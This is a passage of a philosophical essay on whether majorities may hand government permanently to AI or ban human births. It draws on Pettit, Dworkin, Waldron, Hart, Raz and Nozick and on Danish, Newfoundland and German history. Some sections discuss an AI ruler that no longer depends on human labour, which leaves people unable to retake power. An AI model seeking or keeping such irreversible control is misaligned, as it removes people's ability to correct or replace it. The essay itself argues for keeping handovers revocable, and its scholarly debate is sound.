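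Keeping human government and permanently handing it to AI both impose something on the next generation, as a supporter of AI rule might point out, but only the handover takes away their power to vote for the other arrangement. Oddly, this complaint arises only if people go on having children, because a generation that ended human births along with self-government would leave nobody to make it.

### The kind master

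The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the best-known argument that giving up self-government would matter even if the AI were good to people. In *Republicanism* (1997), he says that one agent dominates another when it has the power to interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, even if it never uses that power. A slave with a kind master may do what he likes every day of his life, but only because his master allows it, and he has to watch his master's mood. If freedom meant only that nobody interfered with you, this slave would be free. Pettit thinks that is absurd, and that freedom must therefore mean not having a master.

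On his account, people under an all-powerful AI would be unfree even if it were benevolent, because they could travel, marry and speak their minds only as long as it let them.

However, interference isn't always domination. Pettit's example is Ulysses, who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. The sailors restrain him on his own instructions, so they aren't his masters. Similarly, a government can tax and police its citizens without dominating them if they control it. An AI that governed under a constitution, with limits that people could enforce, might also avoid dominating them.

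How much power people keep then depends on who enforces the rules. If human judges, police and engineers can stop the AI when it breaks them, people have kept a good deal of power, and the handover is limited. If only a second AI can stop the first, people are in the power of the second, or of both if they cooperate. Dividing power among several AIs could help, as separating courts from ministries does, but only if citizens had a reliable way to set one AI against another.

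Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of Pettit, argue that a person's freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, a slave whose kind master will almost certainly never interfere is nearly as free as anyone else. Pettit replies that the slave could then make himself freer by flattering his master, which seems the wrong way to become free. This reply works well for human masters but has less force for an AI that no flattery could move, although people would still be living under an arrangement they had no power to change. If Carter and Kramer are right, what matters is the strength of the evidence that the AI will stay kind, and for a permanent ruler that evidence would have to hold for centuries.

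### Denmark and Newfoundland

In 1660 Denmark was bankrupt after a war with Sweden, and King Frederick III summoned representatives of the nobles, the clergy and the towns to Copenhagen. Peasants, who made up most of the population, had no representatives. The clergy and the townsmen were angry that nobles paid so little tax, and in October they proposed making the crown hereditary instead of elected, which would break the nobles' hold over the king. The nobles refused until the king shut the city gates and doubled the guard. The three groups then couldn't agree on a new constitution, so they left it to him. In January 1661 he had them sign a document that gave him absolute power. The King's Law of 1665 made him answerable to God alone and barred every later king from giving any of his power away.

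The arrangement lasted until 1848. The crown had set up elected advisory assemblies in the 1830s, so some Danes already had political experience. In March 1848, with revolutions spreading across Europe and a crisis developing over the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein, about 15,000 people marched on the palace in Copenhagen. Frederick VII, who had been king for two months, had already dismissed his ministers and agreed to share power. He signed a constitution in June 1849, 188 years after the arrangement began. The change happened because a king broke the rule that was supposed to bind him.

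Newfoundland, then a self-governing dominion of the British Empire, gave up its legislature because of debt. By 1933 interest payments took well over half the government's revenue. A British royal commission recommended a rest from party politics, and the legislature asked London to suspend the constitution. Frederick Alderdice, the prime minister, had promised voters a say before any such change, but they never got one. In February 1934 a governor and six commissioners, all chosen by London, took over. Three of the commissioners were from Newfoundland and three from Britain. This was close to what Locke's section 141 rules out, since legislators gave away a power that voters had only delegated to them.

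Britain had promised to restore self-government at the people's request once Newfoundland was self-supporting. Wartime spending on military bases made it so by the early 1940s, but Britain waited until the war ended to act. In 1946, Newfoundlanders elected a convention to discuss the options. Britain restored their vote but decided the choices itself, putting union with Canada on the ballot after the convention had voted against including it. In the June 1948 referendum, about 45 percent chose a return to self-government, 41 percent chose union with Canada and 14 percent chose to keep the commission. Union with Canada won the July runoff with 52 percent.

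The 1948 vote ended Newfoundland's prospects as an independent country by a margin of fewer than 7,000, and few people now call that illegitimate. This counts against the view that a majority may never do anything permanent. But the losers could still vote on later decisions, both in a province with its own legislature and in Canada as a whole, whereas an electorate that voted for permanent AI rule would lose that ability.

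Both reversals were possible because the rulers depended on people who could refuse them. The Danish king needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to work and subjects to pay taxes, and in the spring of 1848 he couldn't count on any of them. The commissioners in Newfoundland answered to the British government, which answered to British voters, who had little wish to keep running a distant island. An AI that ran the economy and the army with machines wouldn't need anyone's labor or taxes, and it wouldn't die and leave power to a more pliable heir. Early on it would still depend on human technicians and electricity workers, so people could probably undo a handover for a while. After that, they would be in the position of Pettit's slave with the kind master, able to regain control only if the AI chose to return it.

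How long self-government is suspended also matters. After fourteen years, Newfoundland still had people who knew how to run the country. Peter Cashin, who campaigned for self-government in 1948, had been finance minister before the suspension. After a century of AI rule, there might be nobody left who knows how to govern.

### Parliament, people and German law

German constitutional law draws a line much like Locke's. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws by itself. Only the Social Democrats voted against this, since the government had arrested the Communist members or driven them into hiding. The act was due to expire after four years, but the time limit had no effect because by then the parliament contained only Hitler's supporters, who renewed the act.

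The drafters of the 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, wrote Article 79(3) with that history in mind. It bars any majority in parliament, however large, from amending away certain principles, among them human dignity, democracy and the rule that all state authority comes from the people. The Constitutional Court applied the article in its June 2009 ruling on the Lisbon Treaty, which gave the European Union more powers. The judges let Germany ratify the treaty once parliament had strengthened its own role in EU decisions. They did so partly because Germany would remain free to leave the EU. But they held that parliament had no authority to dissolve Germany into a European federal state. Only the German people could decide that, by adopting a new constitution.

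Nobody has asked the court about AI, but a law that made an AI Germany's final lawmaker would be hard to reconcile with the rule that state authority comes from the people, even if every member of parliament voted for it. The harder question is whether the people themselves would have to keep the protected principles if they wrote a new constitution. The judges left that open, and it remains unsettled in German law.

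Article 79(3) also binds people who never voted for it. No referendum approved the Basic Law in 1949, and a German born in 2010 can't elect a party to repeal the article. Rousseau, who thought no law could permanently bind a people, would have objected to the article as well as to a permanent handover to AI. The best defense of the article is that it takes one option from later generations to preserve the rest, whereas a permanent handover takes nearly all of them.

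### Tied to the mast

In a Forethought podcast released in September 2026, Matthew Adelstein and Fin Moorhouse applied the Ulysses comparison to AI, discussing whether humans should be able to take power back after a handover, or whether "we should 'tie ourselves to the mast'". The argument for making the handover irreversible is that people may lose their nerve just when the AI's advice is most valuable. For example, they might take power back because the AI told them to spend a fortune on wild animals, and regret the decision later.

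The comparison with Ulysses doesn't support a permanent handover, however. His sailors untied him once the ship had passed the Sirens, and he had bound only himself. The political theorist Jon Elster, who had made Ulysses famous as a model of how constitutions work, pointed out in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others. A majority that gave up a country's self-government for good would also bind many people who never wanted to give it up.

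Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, responds to the objection that a handover to AI can't be undone. He acknowledges that humans can hold power for a while and then turn it over to AI, but he sees no obvious reason why human power that might later pass to AI is less risky than AI power that might later pass back to humans. He adds that humans have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods.

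His point about human institutions is fair, since an absolute monarchy that lasts 188 years is already bad. But the two arrangements are equally safe only if power can pass in both directions, and whoever holds power largely decides whether it can. Humans who keep control can hand it over later, but once they have given it up, they need the AI's cooperation to get it back. Adelstein proposes a legal process for retaking power, at least if the handover comes early, and training AIs to worry about locking in their own values, as he thinks current models already do. The legal process is useful only while people can enforce it. The training could produce an AI that returned power when asked, which would be much better than one that refused, but people would still be relying on its good character.

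Locke's trust, Rousseau's delegation and Mill's liberty to withdraw all leave room for a majority to put an AI in charge of government, under limits that people can enforce and for as long as they want it there. They leave little room for a handover that nobody could reverse. Even a unanimous vote wouldn't provide the consent of people born the following year, and a majority vote wouldn't provide the minority's consent either. Anyone who still wanted a permanent handover couldn't rely on the vote to justify it. They would have to argue that AI rule would be so good, or human rule so dangerous, that it was worth imposing on people who had never agreed to it, which may turn out to be true.

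The two-threshold view therefore has to drop its third premise, that a majority has the authority to approve a handover nobody could later revoke. Under the revised premise, a majority could approve only a revocable handover. Keeping it revocable would take more than a clause in a constitution. The country would also need people who could still run the power stations and command the army, and it would have to keep training them even when the AI did both jobs better.

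## What do Dworkin's "rights as trumps" stop a majority from doing?

People who lose a vote on revocable AI government can campaign to reverse it, but people who lose a vote to end human births may be too old to have children by the time such a campaign succeeds. On the two-threshold view, no majority may make that second decision for them, so the view needs a kind of right that a majority can't override.

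Dworkin called rights "political trumps held by individuals" in the introduction to *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). By his definition, a person has a right to something if a shared community goal isn't a good enough reason to deny it to them. A later chapter contrasts rights with goals such as economic efficiency, which allow trade-offs. A government pursuing efficiency may tax one industry and subsidize another, because only the total gain matters. If raising children mattered only as part of a goal like that, a government could stop Ana from having a child whenever this helped other people more than it hurt her. If she has a right to have a child, helping other people isn't a good enough reason to stop her.

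A majority's consent might still be enough in an emergency. Dworkin held that a right must withstand the government's ordinary goals, but he allowed that an especially urgent goal could override it.

### Preferences about other people

Dworkin's best-known argument for such rights starts from utilitarianism. In the version he discusses, the best policy satisfies the most preferences, weighted by how strongly people hold them. He thought this was attractive only because it treats people as equals by weighing everyone's preferences on the same scale.

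Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about one's own share of goods and liberties, from external preferences, which are about how other people should fare. Someone who wants a pool to swim in has a personal preference for it, while a neighbor who never swims but thinks swimmers deserve a pool has an external one.

In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981, shortened in 1984 as "Rights as Trumps"), Dworkin explained what is wrong with counting external preferences. A constitution that counted Sarah's wishes twice as much as anyone else's would plainly be unequal. But if the constitution counted everyone's wishes equally, and a great many people adored Sarah and wanted her wishes to count double, adding those people's preferences to the total would give her much the same advantage. Counting the preferences of Nazis would harm Jews in the same way.

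A utilitarian could reply that officials needn't agree with the Nazis, and would only be recording that Nazis are disappointed when Jews do well. Dworkin answered that under utilitarianism, nobody's wishes count for less because of who they are, so a utilitarian can't both condemn the Nazi's view as unjust and try to satisfy it. He had earlier called the problem a form of double counting, but by 1981 he treated that phrase as a summary and rested his case on this contradiction.

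Officials can't simply exclude external preferences, because voters don't give their reasons on their ballots and often have several. A man who objects to large families next door may dislike the noise and despise their religion, without knowing which matters more to him. Dworkin therefore proposed working out which decisions external preferences are likely to swing, and using rights to protect people's freedom in those areas. One of these is the right of moral independence, which means that nobody should lose goods or liberties because others think their way of living is ignoble or wrong.

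### A vote to ban births

Suppose nine people vote on whether to ban births. Three want children. Two don't, and expect housing to get cheaper if births stop. The other four expect no personal benefit but think humans should make way for better minds. The table shows the strength of each person's preference, with a minus sign for those against the ban.

| Voters | Vote | Personal preference (each) | External preference (each) |
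|---|---|---|---|
| 3 who want children | Against | −10 | 0 |
| 2 who want cheaper housing | For | +4 | 0 |
| 4 who want humans to make way | For | 0 | +6 |

The ban passes by six votes to three. It also narrowly passes the utilitarian test, since −30 + 8 + 24 = +2. Without the external preferences, it would lose by three votes to two and the total would be −22. Dworkin thought a right should block this kind of decision.

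His rule also excludes some of the preferences against the ban. Suppose two childless pensioners join the vote and oppose the ban because they want humanity to continue. They want nothing for themselves, so their preferences would probably count as external too. The same is true of many people who would hate to see the species end but won't have any more children.

Dworkin accepted voting on principle, and said that a democracy may vote for foreign aid or for conservation on behalf of later generations. But he rejected treating the popularity of a moral view as an argument for it. The pensioners can try to convince others that the end of humanity would be a terrible loss, but they can't cite the number of people who agree with them as a reason.

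### Hart and Raz

H. L. A. Hart attacked this theory in a 1979 essay that Nino (1992) reprinted in *Rights*. He argued that counting external preferences isn't unfair, because the neighbor who wants a pool for the swimmers has one preference, which counts once. Ignoring it, he said, would treat the neighbor as less than an equal. Dworkin replied that preferences aren't like votes. Someone who votes for Sarah's benefit has used up their vote, but someone whose preference about Sarah is counted still has their preferences about their own life counted in full.

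Hart's more damaging objection is that people also need protection from personal preferences. Suppose the six supporters all want the ban because it would make housing cheaper, and each has a personal preference of +6 for it. The ban still passes by six votes to three, and the total is now 36 − 30, or +6. Nobody has an external preference, so Dworkin's argument gives the three would-be parents no right, although they lose exactly what they lost before. Hart thought that some liberties are too important to leave to numbers, whatever the majority's motives.

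Dworkin seems to accept the first part of this. He said that when the case for a law doesn't depend on disapproval of the minority, outvoting them doesn't deny their equality, and their interests must regrettably give way. But he also said that external preferences were only one possible ground for rights, so another argument might still protect the would-be parents.

Hart added that unequal treatment is the wrong complaint to make about many prohibitions, since a tyrant who bans one religion doesn't improve matters by banning all of them. His point applies to a ban on births, which would cover everyone. Dworkin answered that we don't need rights to condemn a ruler who forbids everyone to have sex on pain of death, because no sensible account of the community's welfare could support such a law. That may be true of a mad tyrant's law, but the ban in the worked example has some support from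 the community's welfare, so Dworkin would need rights to condemn it.

Joseph Raz, who criticized Dworkin's theory in 1978, set out a simpler alternative in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In his view, a person has a right when some interest of theirs is important enough to put other people under a duty. The interest in having a child is plausibly that important. If so, the right would protect would-be parents from both versions of the ban, because it would depend on what they stood to lose and not on why the others voted for it.

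Raz's theory is less helpful to someone who claims a right that the species should continue. He doubted that individuals have rights to collective goods, such as living in a tolerant society, because one person's interest rarely justifies burdening everybody else. Leaving a couple alone to have a child burdens other people very little, but keeping humanity going could burden them heavily if few of them wanted children.

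### A trump is not a veto

If Chloe has a veto over a policy, she can block it whatever the arguments in its favor, whereas a trump only defeats justifications of a certain kind. The legal scholar Richard Pildes thought that Dworkin's rights protected certain key interests from any demand made for the general good. In *Pildes on Dworkin's theory of rights*, Waldron (2000) replied that they limit the reasons a state may act on.

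Dworkin's treatment of pornography shows the difference. The right to moral independence prevents a government from banning pornography on the ground that most people find it degrading. But if pornography turned out to cause a lot of violent crime, the government could restrict it, just as it could restrict the Bible or Shakespeare if they did. The people who enjoyed pornography would have as strong an interest in it as before, but they would no longer have a right that trumped the ban.

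The justification for banning births could change in the same way. If a virus spread from newborn babies and killed most people who caught it, a ban on births until doctors found a vaccine wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion of parents. A veto would let Chloe stop the ban, but under Dworkin's theory it might well stand despite her refusal. Many courts are even further from giving her a veto. Möller, in *Dworkin's Theory of Rights in the Age of Proportionality*, contrasts trumps with the approach that now dominates, in which judges weigh a right against competing interests.

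The two-threshold view needs three further claims to get from trumps to a rule that everyone must agree. Each person must hold the right separately, so that nobody else's agreement can replace theirs. The right must also withstand every reason that anyone is likely to give for a ban. And imposing the ban on a person must wrong them unless they have waived the right. Dworkin thought that individuals hold rights, but he didn't think that every right withstands every reason, and waiver has little place in his theory.

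Consent has a much larger place in Hart's account of rights than in Dworkin's. Hart thought of the holder of a legal right as a small-scale sovereign, who can enforce another person's duty or release them from it. But Nino observes that jurists have long disagreed about whether legal rights protect people's choices or their interests. Someone who takes the second view can hold that a person may not waive certain rights.

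If we accept all of these further claims, they require unanimity even without a separate voting rule. Lifting a ban that covered eight billion people would take eight billion waivers. Even if each person independently had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about 1 in 3,000.

But Chloe's refusal would achieve less than the two-threshold view implies. She has a right not to be stopped from having a child, which lets her veto a ban that applies to her but not the end of the human lineage. If everyone else decided not to have children, they could respect this right by letting her have one, assuming she could find a willing partner or donor, and the species would probably still die out a generation later. A government could also respect objectors' rights by exempting them from the ban, even if there were too few of them to sustain a population.

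### The decision to have a child

Dworkin's argument about external preferences also applies poorly to the successionists' own reasoning. He aimed it at governments that try to satisfy people's preferences, and he said that the case for a particular right depends partly on which goal it has to trump. Derek Shiller's argument for extinction depends on how good the lives of AIs could be, not on what living people want, so leaving out external preferences doesn't weaken it.

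*Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin's book on abortion and euthanasia, comes closer to answering Shiller. It defends a right of procreative autonomy, a right to control one's own part in having children unless the state has a compelling reason to interfere. Dworkin distinguished the objection that abortion harms a fetus with interests of its own from the objection that it insults the intrinsic value, or sanctity, of human life. He thought an early fetus has no interests because it has never been conscious, so a ban on early abortion has to rely on sanctity.

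Dworkin argued that convictions about the sanctity of life are essentially religious, even in people who don't believe in God. A state may encourage citizens to think seriously about them, but it may not force everyone to live by the majority's answer. He added that if a majority could forbid abortion for the sake of sanctity, it could also require abortion. Voters might decide, for example, that giving birth to a severely disabled child showed disrespect for life, and require abortions in such cases.

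A successionist ban would go further and stop every birth. Shiller's AIs don't yet exist, so on Dworkin's account they have no interests for a government to protect. A ban for their sake would impose one view of which lives are most worth creating, but procreative autonomy leaves that question to each possible parent. This argument is probably Dworkin's strongest support for the two-threshold view, because it protects would-be parents even when nobody disapproves of them.

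It would be harder to apply if conscious AIs already existed. A government would then have to consider their interests, and a severe shortage of electricity or land might give it a compelling reason to limit family size. But it is hard to see how a shortage could justify forbidding every birth, since a small human population would need very little.

Dworkin did care whether humanity survived. In *Life's Dominion* he described our concern for future generations as a sense that human survival and flourishing are sacred. He didn't consider it a matter of justice, since people who never exist have no rights to violate. This view would let a government encourage people to have children, but wouldn't give anyone a right to make others have them.

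### A part in government

In *Freedom's Law* (1996), Dworkin asked why a majority's decision should bind people who voted against it. He answered that it binds them if they are genuine members of the community that made it, as a violinist is a member of an orchestra. To treat someone as a member, a community must give that person a part in its decisions, meaning a chance to influence them, which others may not limit because they think poorly of the person's abilities or opinions. It must also give the person a stake in those decisions, by showing equal concern for their interests. Finally, it must give the person independence, by leaving them to form their own convictions about how to live. Dworkin called this the constitutional conception of democracy, and in later books the partnership conception.

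Waldron accepts much of this in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*. He agrees that even people with a vote have little reason to treat a majority's decisions as legitimate if that majority holds their interests in contempt. He is less sure about the argument from independence.

An AI that ran the ministries while people kept their elections could satisfy all of Dworkin's conditions. An AI that ruled permanently without elections might still satisfy two of them, by caring for everyone's interests and leaving their convictions alone, but nobody would have a part in its decisions. The players in Dworkin's orchestra don't lose control of their lives by following a conductor who decides how to play each piece. However, they can leave the orchestra, which people couldn't do under an AI government that ruled everywhere.

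Matthew Adelstein argues for a handover on the grounds that AIs would decide better than people. This conflicts with the condition that people have a part in government, because a handover would take away their influence based on a judgment about their abilities. Ranking all humans equally, below the AI, wouldn't give them that part back. Dworkin also considered a case where unelected experts could strike down any law they thought unjust. Even if the experts always improved the laws, he wrote, people would govern themselves less, and better laws couldn't make up for that loss.

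Dworkin accepted that unelected judges could strike down laws that violated the conditions of membership, and said that democracy neither requires nor forbids giving judges the last word. By that reasoning, an AI might serve as a constitutional court if it protected people's part in government and left ordinary lawmaking to them.

Citizens who no longer had any part in government would therefore cease to be members in Dworkin's sense. The original vote might bind them, since they took part in it, but they would have no duty to treat the AI's later laws as their own community's decisions. They might have other reasons to obey, such as avoiding traffic accidents or keeping the peace, but people living under a tolerable dictator have those reasons too.

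Dworkin's theory gives people a strong objection to permanent AI rule as well as to a ban on births. This is awkward for the two-threshold view, whose fifth premise says that ending the lineage would violate a trumping right and that handing over control would not. His work can support that distinction only if the handover is revocable and leaves everyone a real say.

### Who decides which rights people have?

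Ana may be certain that she has a right to have a child. Ben, who takes rights just as seriously, may think this right lapses once AIs could make much better use of the resources. Calling the right a trump doesn't settle their disagreement. Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, argues that voters and their representatives should settle such disputes. Giving these disputes to a supreme court wouldn't avoid majority rule, because judges also disagree about rights and settle it by majority vote.

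Waldron (1998), in *Participation*, explains that this doesn't make the right to vote weightier than other rights. It is the right best suited to situations where reasonable people disagree about what their other rights are. He also denies that legislatures inevitably neglect minorities. In the 1960s the British Parliament debated abortion, homosexuality and the death penalty at length, and reached liberal decisions on all three without a court compelling it to.

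Dworkin replied in *Freedom's Law* that a majority has authority only if it respects the conditions of membership, so it would be judging its own case if it had the final word on whether it had respected them. Waldron answers that any final authority, including a court, judges its own case. An AI with the final word on rights would do the same, and Waldron's complaint that judges disenfranchise ordinary citizens would apply to it at least as strongly.

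People who will never exist can't disagree with anyone, so Waldron's argument about how to settle disagreements gives them no vote. It would let the living decide to have no successors, as they decided the law on abortion, but only in a society with democratic institutions in good working order, where most people are committed to individual rights, including those of minorities. An electorate ready to forbid its neighbors to have children might not meet that description.

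The argument also works best when a democracy continues after the vote. Britons who lost the debate over hanging in 1965 could campaign for the rest of their lives to bring it back, and so could their children. Opponents of a ban on births would have perhaps thirty or forty years before nearly everyone was too old to have a child. After that, winning elections would not let them reverse the decision unless technology offered another way.

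Waldron distinguishes the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights are at stake in it. These are often different groups. Gay men were a small minority in 1967, for example, but many heterosexual members of Parliament voted to legalize their relationships. Waldron thinks the tyranny of the majority is a serious worry mainly when the two groups coincide. They do in the worked vote, where the three people who lose are the only three who want children. In a real electorate, most people over fifty could vote for a ban on having children with little effect on their own plans. Waldron makes a good case for letting voters decide how much public money should go to families and to machines, but a much weaker one for letting them forbid their younger neighbors to have children.

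## What do Nozick's side constraints require for each decision?

Dworkin's trumps defeat only some of the reasons a majority might give for banning births, and an urgent enough goal can override the trumps. Robert Nozick wanted stricter limits, and he opened *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with the claim that individuals have rights, and that there are things no person or group may do to them.

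In chapter 3, Nozick contrasts two ways of caring about rights. The first, which he calls a "utilitarianism of rights", treats them as a goal and tries to minimize the total number of violations, weighted by their seriousness. Suppose a mob enraged by a crime is killing people and burning part of a town, and officials could calm it by punishing a man they know to be innocent. A utilitarian of rights would punish him, because that one violation would prevent many.

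Nozick instead treats rights as side constraints. Officials must first rule out every action that violates someone's rights, then choose the remaining action that best serves their goal. They may send in the police or plead with the mob, but may not punish the innocent man, even if nothing else will work.

The same reasoning applies to births. Suppose a militia of successionists will sterilize ten prisoners unless the government sterilizes Chloe, who refuses. A utilitarian of rights would sterilize Chloe, because one violation is better than ten. Under a side constraint, the government may negotiate or attempt a rescue, but it may not sterilize her.

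### One life each

Nozick argues that someone can rationally care so much about forced sterilization and yet let ten people suffer it, because people are separate from one another. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, and a utilitarian thinks a society should make similar trade-offs, in which some people lose so that others gain more. But the dentist's patient both suffers the pain and benefits from it, whereas if the government sterilizes Chloe for other people's sake, she suffers and they benefit. No larger being called society benefits, and Chloe has no other life in which to be compensated.

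This argument needs more support than Nozick gave it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*. A utilitarian can think that less suffering is better than more, whoever suffers it, without believing that society is a kind of person. To her, a trip to the dentist is just a case where the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. Nozick therefore has to argue that one person's gain can't make up for another's loss. Even that would show only that Chloe has no duty to volunteer. Nozick made the further claim that other people wrong her if they force her, but he didn't argue for it separately. Most people would still accept that claim in the case of forced surgery.

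If Nozick is right, no number of votes can make it permissible to sterilize or kill Chloe against her will. Ben has no right to do either, nor does Ana, and they don't acquire one by voting together. Eight billion voters would also lack that right, so they couldn't pass it on to a government.

The value of AI successors makes no difference either. Nozick imagined "utility monsters", beings who gain far more from each sacrifice than the victims lose. He thought utilitarianism was seriously embarrassed by them because it seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster. He also asked utilitarians whether it would be acceptable to kill someone painlessly if you immediately created another person who would be just as happy. Derek Shiller's proposal to replace humanity with AIs that have better lives resembles both cases. If sterilizing Chloe would give a quadrillion AIs one unit of happiness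 each and take a million units from her, the total gain would be a billion times her loss. On Nozick's view, that would not entitle anyone to sterilize her.

Nozick was less certain about beings that might rank above us. Many people think we may sacrifice animals for humans but never humans for animals, and he wondered whether something could stand to us as we stand to animals. He imagined visitors from another planet who pass through every human stage of moral development in childhood, then through fourteen more that they can't explain to us. The visitors claim that they may sacrifice us for their own well-being. Nozick didn't say whether they were right. He pointed out that every case people have faced fits both the theory that nobody may sacrifice a human being and the theory that only higher beings may. Since nobody has met a higher being, we can't use those cases to choose between the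 theories.

A successionist could put AI in the place of the visitors. That would leave a gap in Chloe's protection, but only if the AI had more than superior intelligence. Nozick doubted that great intelligence alone could explain why a creature has rights. He conjectured that the explanation involves people's ability to shape their lives by an overall plan, and so to give them meaning. Chloe has that ability, and she wouldn't lose it because an AI had more. Nozick also remarked that the last stage of a development isn't always the best, since people reach senility after all the other stages.

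### Catastrophes

Nozick left open whether side constraints hold in every emergency. In a footnote he asked whether people may violate them to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", and said he hoped largely to avoid the question.

The footnote wouldn't help a successionist who complains that a splendid AI civilization might never exist. That may be a great loss, but it is hard to call it a horror when nobody would suffer from it. The case for using the footnote would be stronger if vast numbers of conscious AIs already existed and were in agony for lack of electricity. Even then, people could ration electricity, and one more child uses very little of it. The successionist would have to show that only sterilizing people against their will could end the agony.

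Self-defense is a separate exception. Nozick thought his ban on aggression allowed force against an innocent threat, such as a man someone has thrown down a well towards you. If Chloe's baby were certain to spread a deadly virus, people who stopped the pregnancy might be defending themselves rather than sacrificing her. Nozick admitted he was avoiding hard questions, including how much force is permissible and whether the innocent person may fight back.

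Richard Arneson thinks Nozick's main argument proves much less than Nozick wanted. In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), he says chapter 3 slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons may show that we can't treat a person merely as a resource for others, but this doesn't mean other people's needs count for nothing. If a drop of Chloe's blood would provide a vaccine for a million people and she refused, many of us would want someone to prick her finger anyway, which an absolute constraint would forbid.

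Many philosophers who believe in constraints would reply that constraints have limits. Rawling, in *Deontology*, describes a threshold constraint as a ban on a kind of act that holds only up to a certain point. For example, it might be wrong to kill one innocent person to save two, but permissible to kill one to save a million. (This threshold is an amount of harm, unrelated to the two voting rules in the two-threshold view.) Critics object that any cutoff would be arbitrary, because it is hard to believe that saving a million lives justifies the killing if saving 999,999 doesn't. But people use many boundaries they can't locate exactly, such as the one between childhood and adulthood.

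The threshold reply makes Nozick's theory easier to accept, but it lets a large enough disaster override Chloe's veto. If the happiness that AIs might one day enjoy counts towards the threshold, successionists could pass almost any limit by appealing to a quadrillion happy AIs, and the constraint would fail to stop them. So the threshold would have to count only disasters that befall somebody, and exclude the benefits of creating new beings. A successionist would dispute this restriction, but anyone who thinks that we don't wrong people by failing to create them has a reason to accept it.

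### The Tale of the Slave

Under Nozick's theory, nobody may kill or sterilize a person who refuses, outside an extreme emergency. This supports at least part of the second half of the two-threshold view. His theory conflicts with the first half, which lets a majority give control to AI over a minority's objections. In chapter 9, he tells a nine-stage story about a slave and asks readers to imagine that they are the slave.

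1. Your master is brutal and beats you whenever he likes.
2. He becomes kinder. He beats you only for breaking his stated rules, and gives you some free time.
3. He has a group of slaves, and shares things out among you according to need, merit and so on.
4. He makes you all work for him three days a week and leaves you the other four.
5. He lets you take jobs in the city, but you must send him three-sevenths of your wages. He can change that fraction, call you back in an emergency, and forbid dangerous activities, such as mountain climbing, that threaten his income.
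6. He lets all 10,000 of his slaves vote on how to use these powers, except you. Their decisions bind you too.
7. The 10,000 let you join their discussions, but not vote.
8. They let you fill in a ballot, which they will open only if they are exactly tied. They have never been tied.
9. They count your vote along with theirs. It makes a difference only when they are tied.

Nozick then asks which of these changes made it no longer the story of a slave. The blog post *A Heap of Slavery* argues that he intended the answer "none of them", and that he wasn't just using the old puzzle about heaps. In that puzzle, adding one pebble never seems enough to turn a few pebbles into a heap, so it seems that no pile is a heap. Some of the changes in Nozick's story are large, and a slave would welcome nearly all of them, but at every stage somebody else has the power to decide how you live, and you never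 gave them that power.

Nozick says that if the master gives up his power for good at stage 6, you have simply exchanged one master for 10,000. If those 10,000 later voted to give their power to an AI, you would again have a single master, though perhaps a kinder one. Nozick's objection would be the same whoever received the power, because the voters had no rightful power over you to transfer.

The story is a much better argument against unlimited majority rule than against majority rule itself. The voters at stage 9 can take any fraction of your wages and forbid any hobby, and you can't leave. Someone could reasonably answer that no single change ends the slavery, but that a free choice of work, an equal vote, and a constitution that stopped the voters from banning mountain climbing would together end it. Thomas Christiano would add that stage 9 matters more than Nozick suggests, because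 it is the first stage at which the others treat you as an equal.

### Everyone owning everyone

In his other story in chapter 9, Nozick describes how a majority could acquire such power without violating anybody's rights. He calls the result "demoktesis", ownership of the people, by the people and for the people.

Nozick's story begins when some people who want money sell shares in themselves. Buyers get a say in what jobs the sellers may do, which drugs they may take, how much of their income goes to other people's purposes, and when they must fight. Some sellers end up controlled by one or two large shareholders, so later sellers limit how many of their shares any one person can hold. Ownership then becomes so scattered that people spend their lives at shareholders' meetings, voting on matters such as one another's hairstyles. Finally, they hold a three-day convention and trade until everybody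 owns one share in each right over everybody else.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe make this trade. Each divides the right to run their own life into three shares, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. Everyone still has three shares, now one in each person, so the exchange looks even. But Ana and Ben together hold two of the three shares in Chloe, and can outvote her about her own job.

Nozick says in his preface that he designed this tale to make a large state look unattractive. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) says it makes the same point as the Tale of the Slave. Real majorities exercise the powers of those shareholders, although most people never sold them shares in themselves.

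For example, Nozick thought that taxing away the earnings of five hours' work was like making someone work five hours for another person's purposes. He compared a man who is happy watching sunsets, which are free, with a man who works extra hours to pay for movie tickets. Nobody would force the first man to spend his evenings working for the poor, so Nozick asked why a government may take the second man's ticket money. He concluded that people who can take this money have made themselves part-owners of the taxpayer.

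The handover most people imagine would give AI the powers of a modern government, including taxation and conscription. Nozick thought an institution that needs each person's consent is unjust if anyone would refuse, unless it could also have arisen justly in a way that didn't need consent. Chloe's refusal would therefore protect her from an AI that taxed and drafted her, just as it protects her from sterilization.

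Nozick allowed people to consent to more than Locke or Mill did. He believed that a free society would let a person sell himself into slavery, so Ana could put herself under an AI's orders for life, but she couldn't do the same to Chloe or the next generation. He noted that even if every living person signed such a contract, the free system would start again when their children came of age. In the demoktesis story, some young people refuse to sign themselves over to the corporation. Its defenders say they agreed tacitly by growing up there, which convinces almost nobody. Others tell them to leave, but the corporation won't give up control of any land, and no settlement on Mars has lasted longer than six months.

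Nozick did accept one kind of government that doesn't need everyone's agreement, the minimal state, which only protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. He argued that it could grow out of private protection firms. One firm would come to dominate a territory and stop outsiders from enforcing justice in ways that endangered its customers, and it would owe those outsiders protection in return. If that firm's police and judges were AIs, an AI could rightfully govern Chloe against her will without ever holding a vote, but it couldn't tax her to pay for schools.

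### Buying the economy

AI could gain control of the economy without anybody voting on it. For Nozick, owning a thing means having the right to decide what happens to it, within the limits of other people's rights. People can acquire something that nobody owned, or receive it from its owner through a gift or a voluntary exchange. Any distribution that arises from a just starting point by these steps is just, however unequal. If somebody breaks the rules, for instance by theft or fraud, a further principle requires putting things right.

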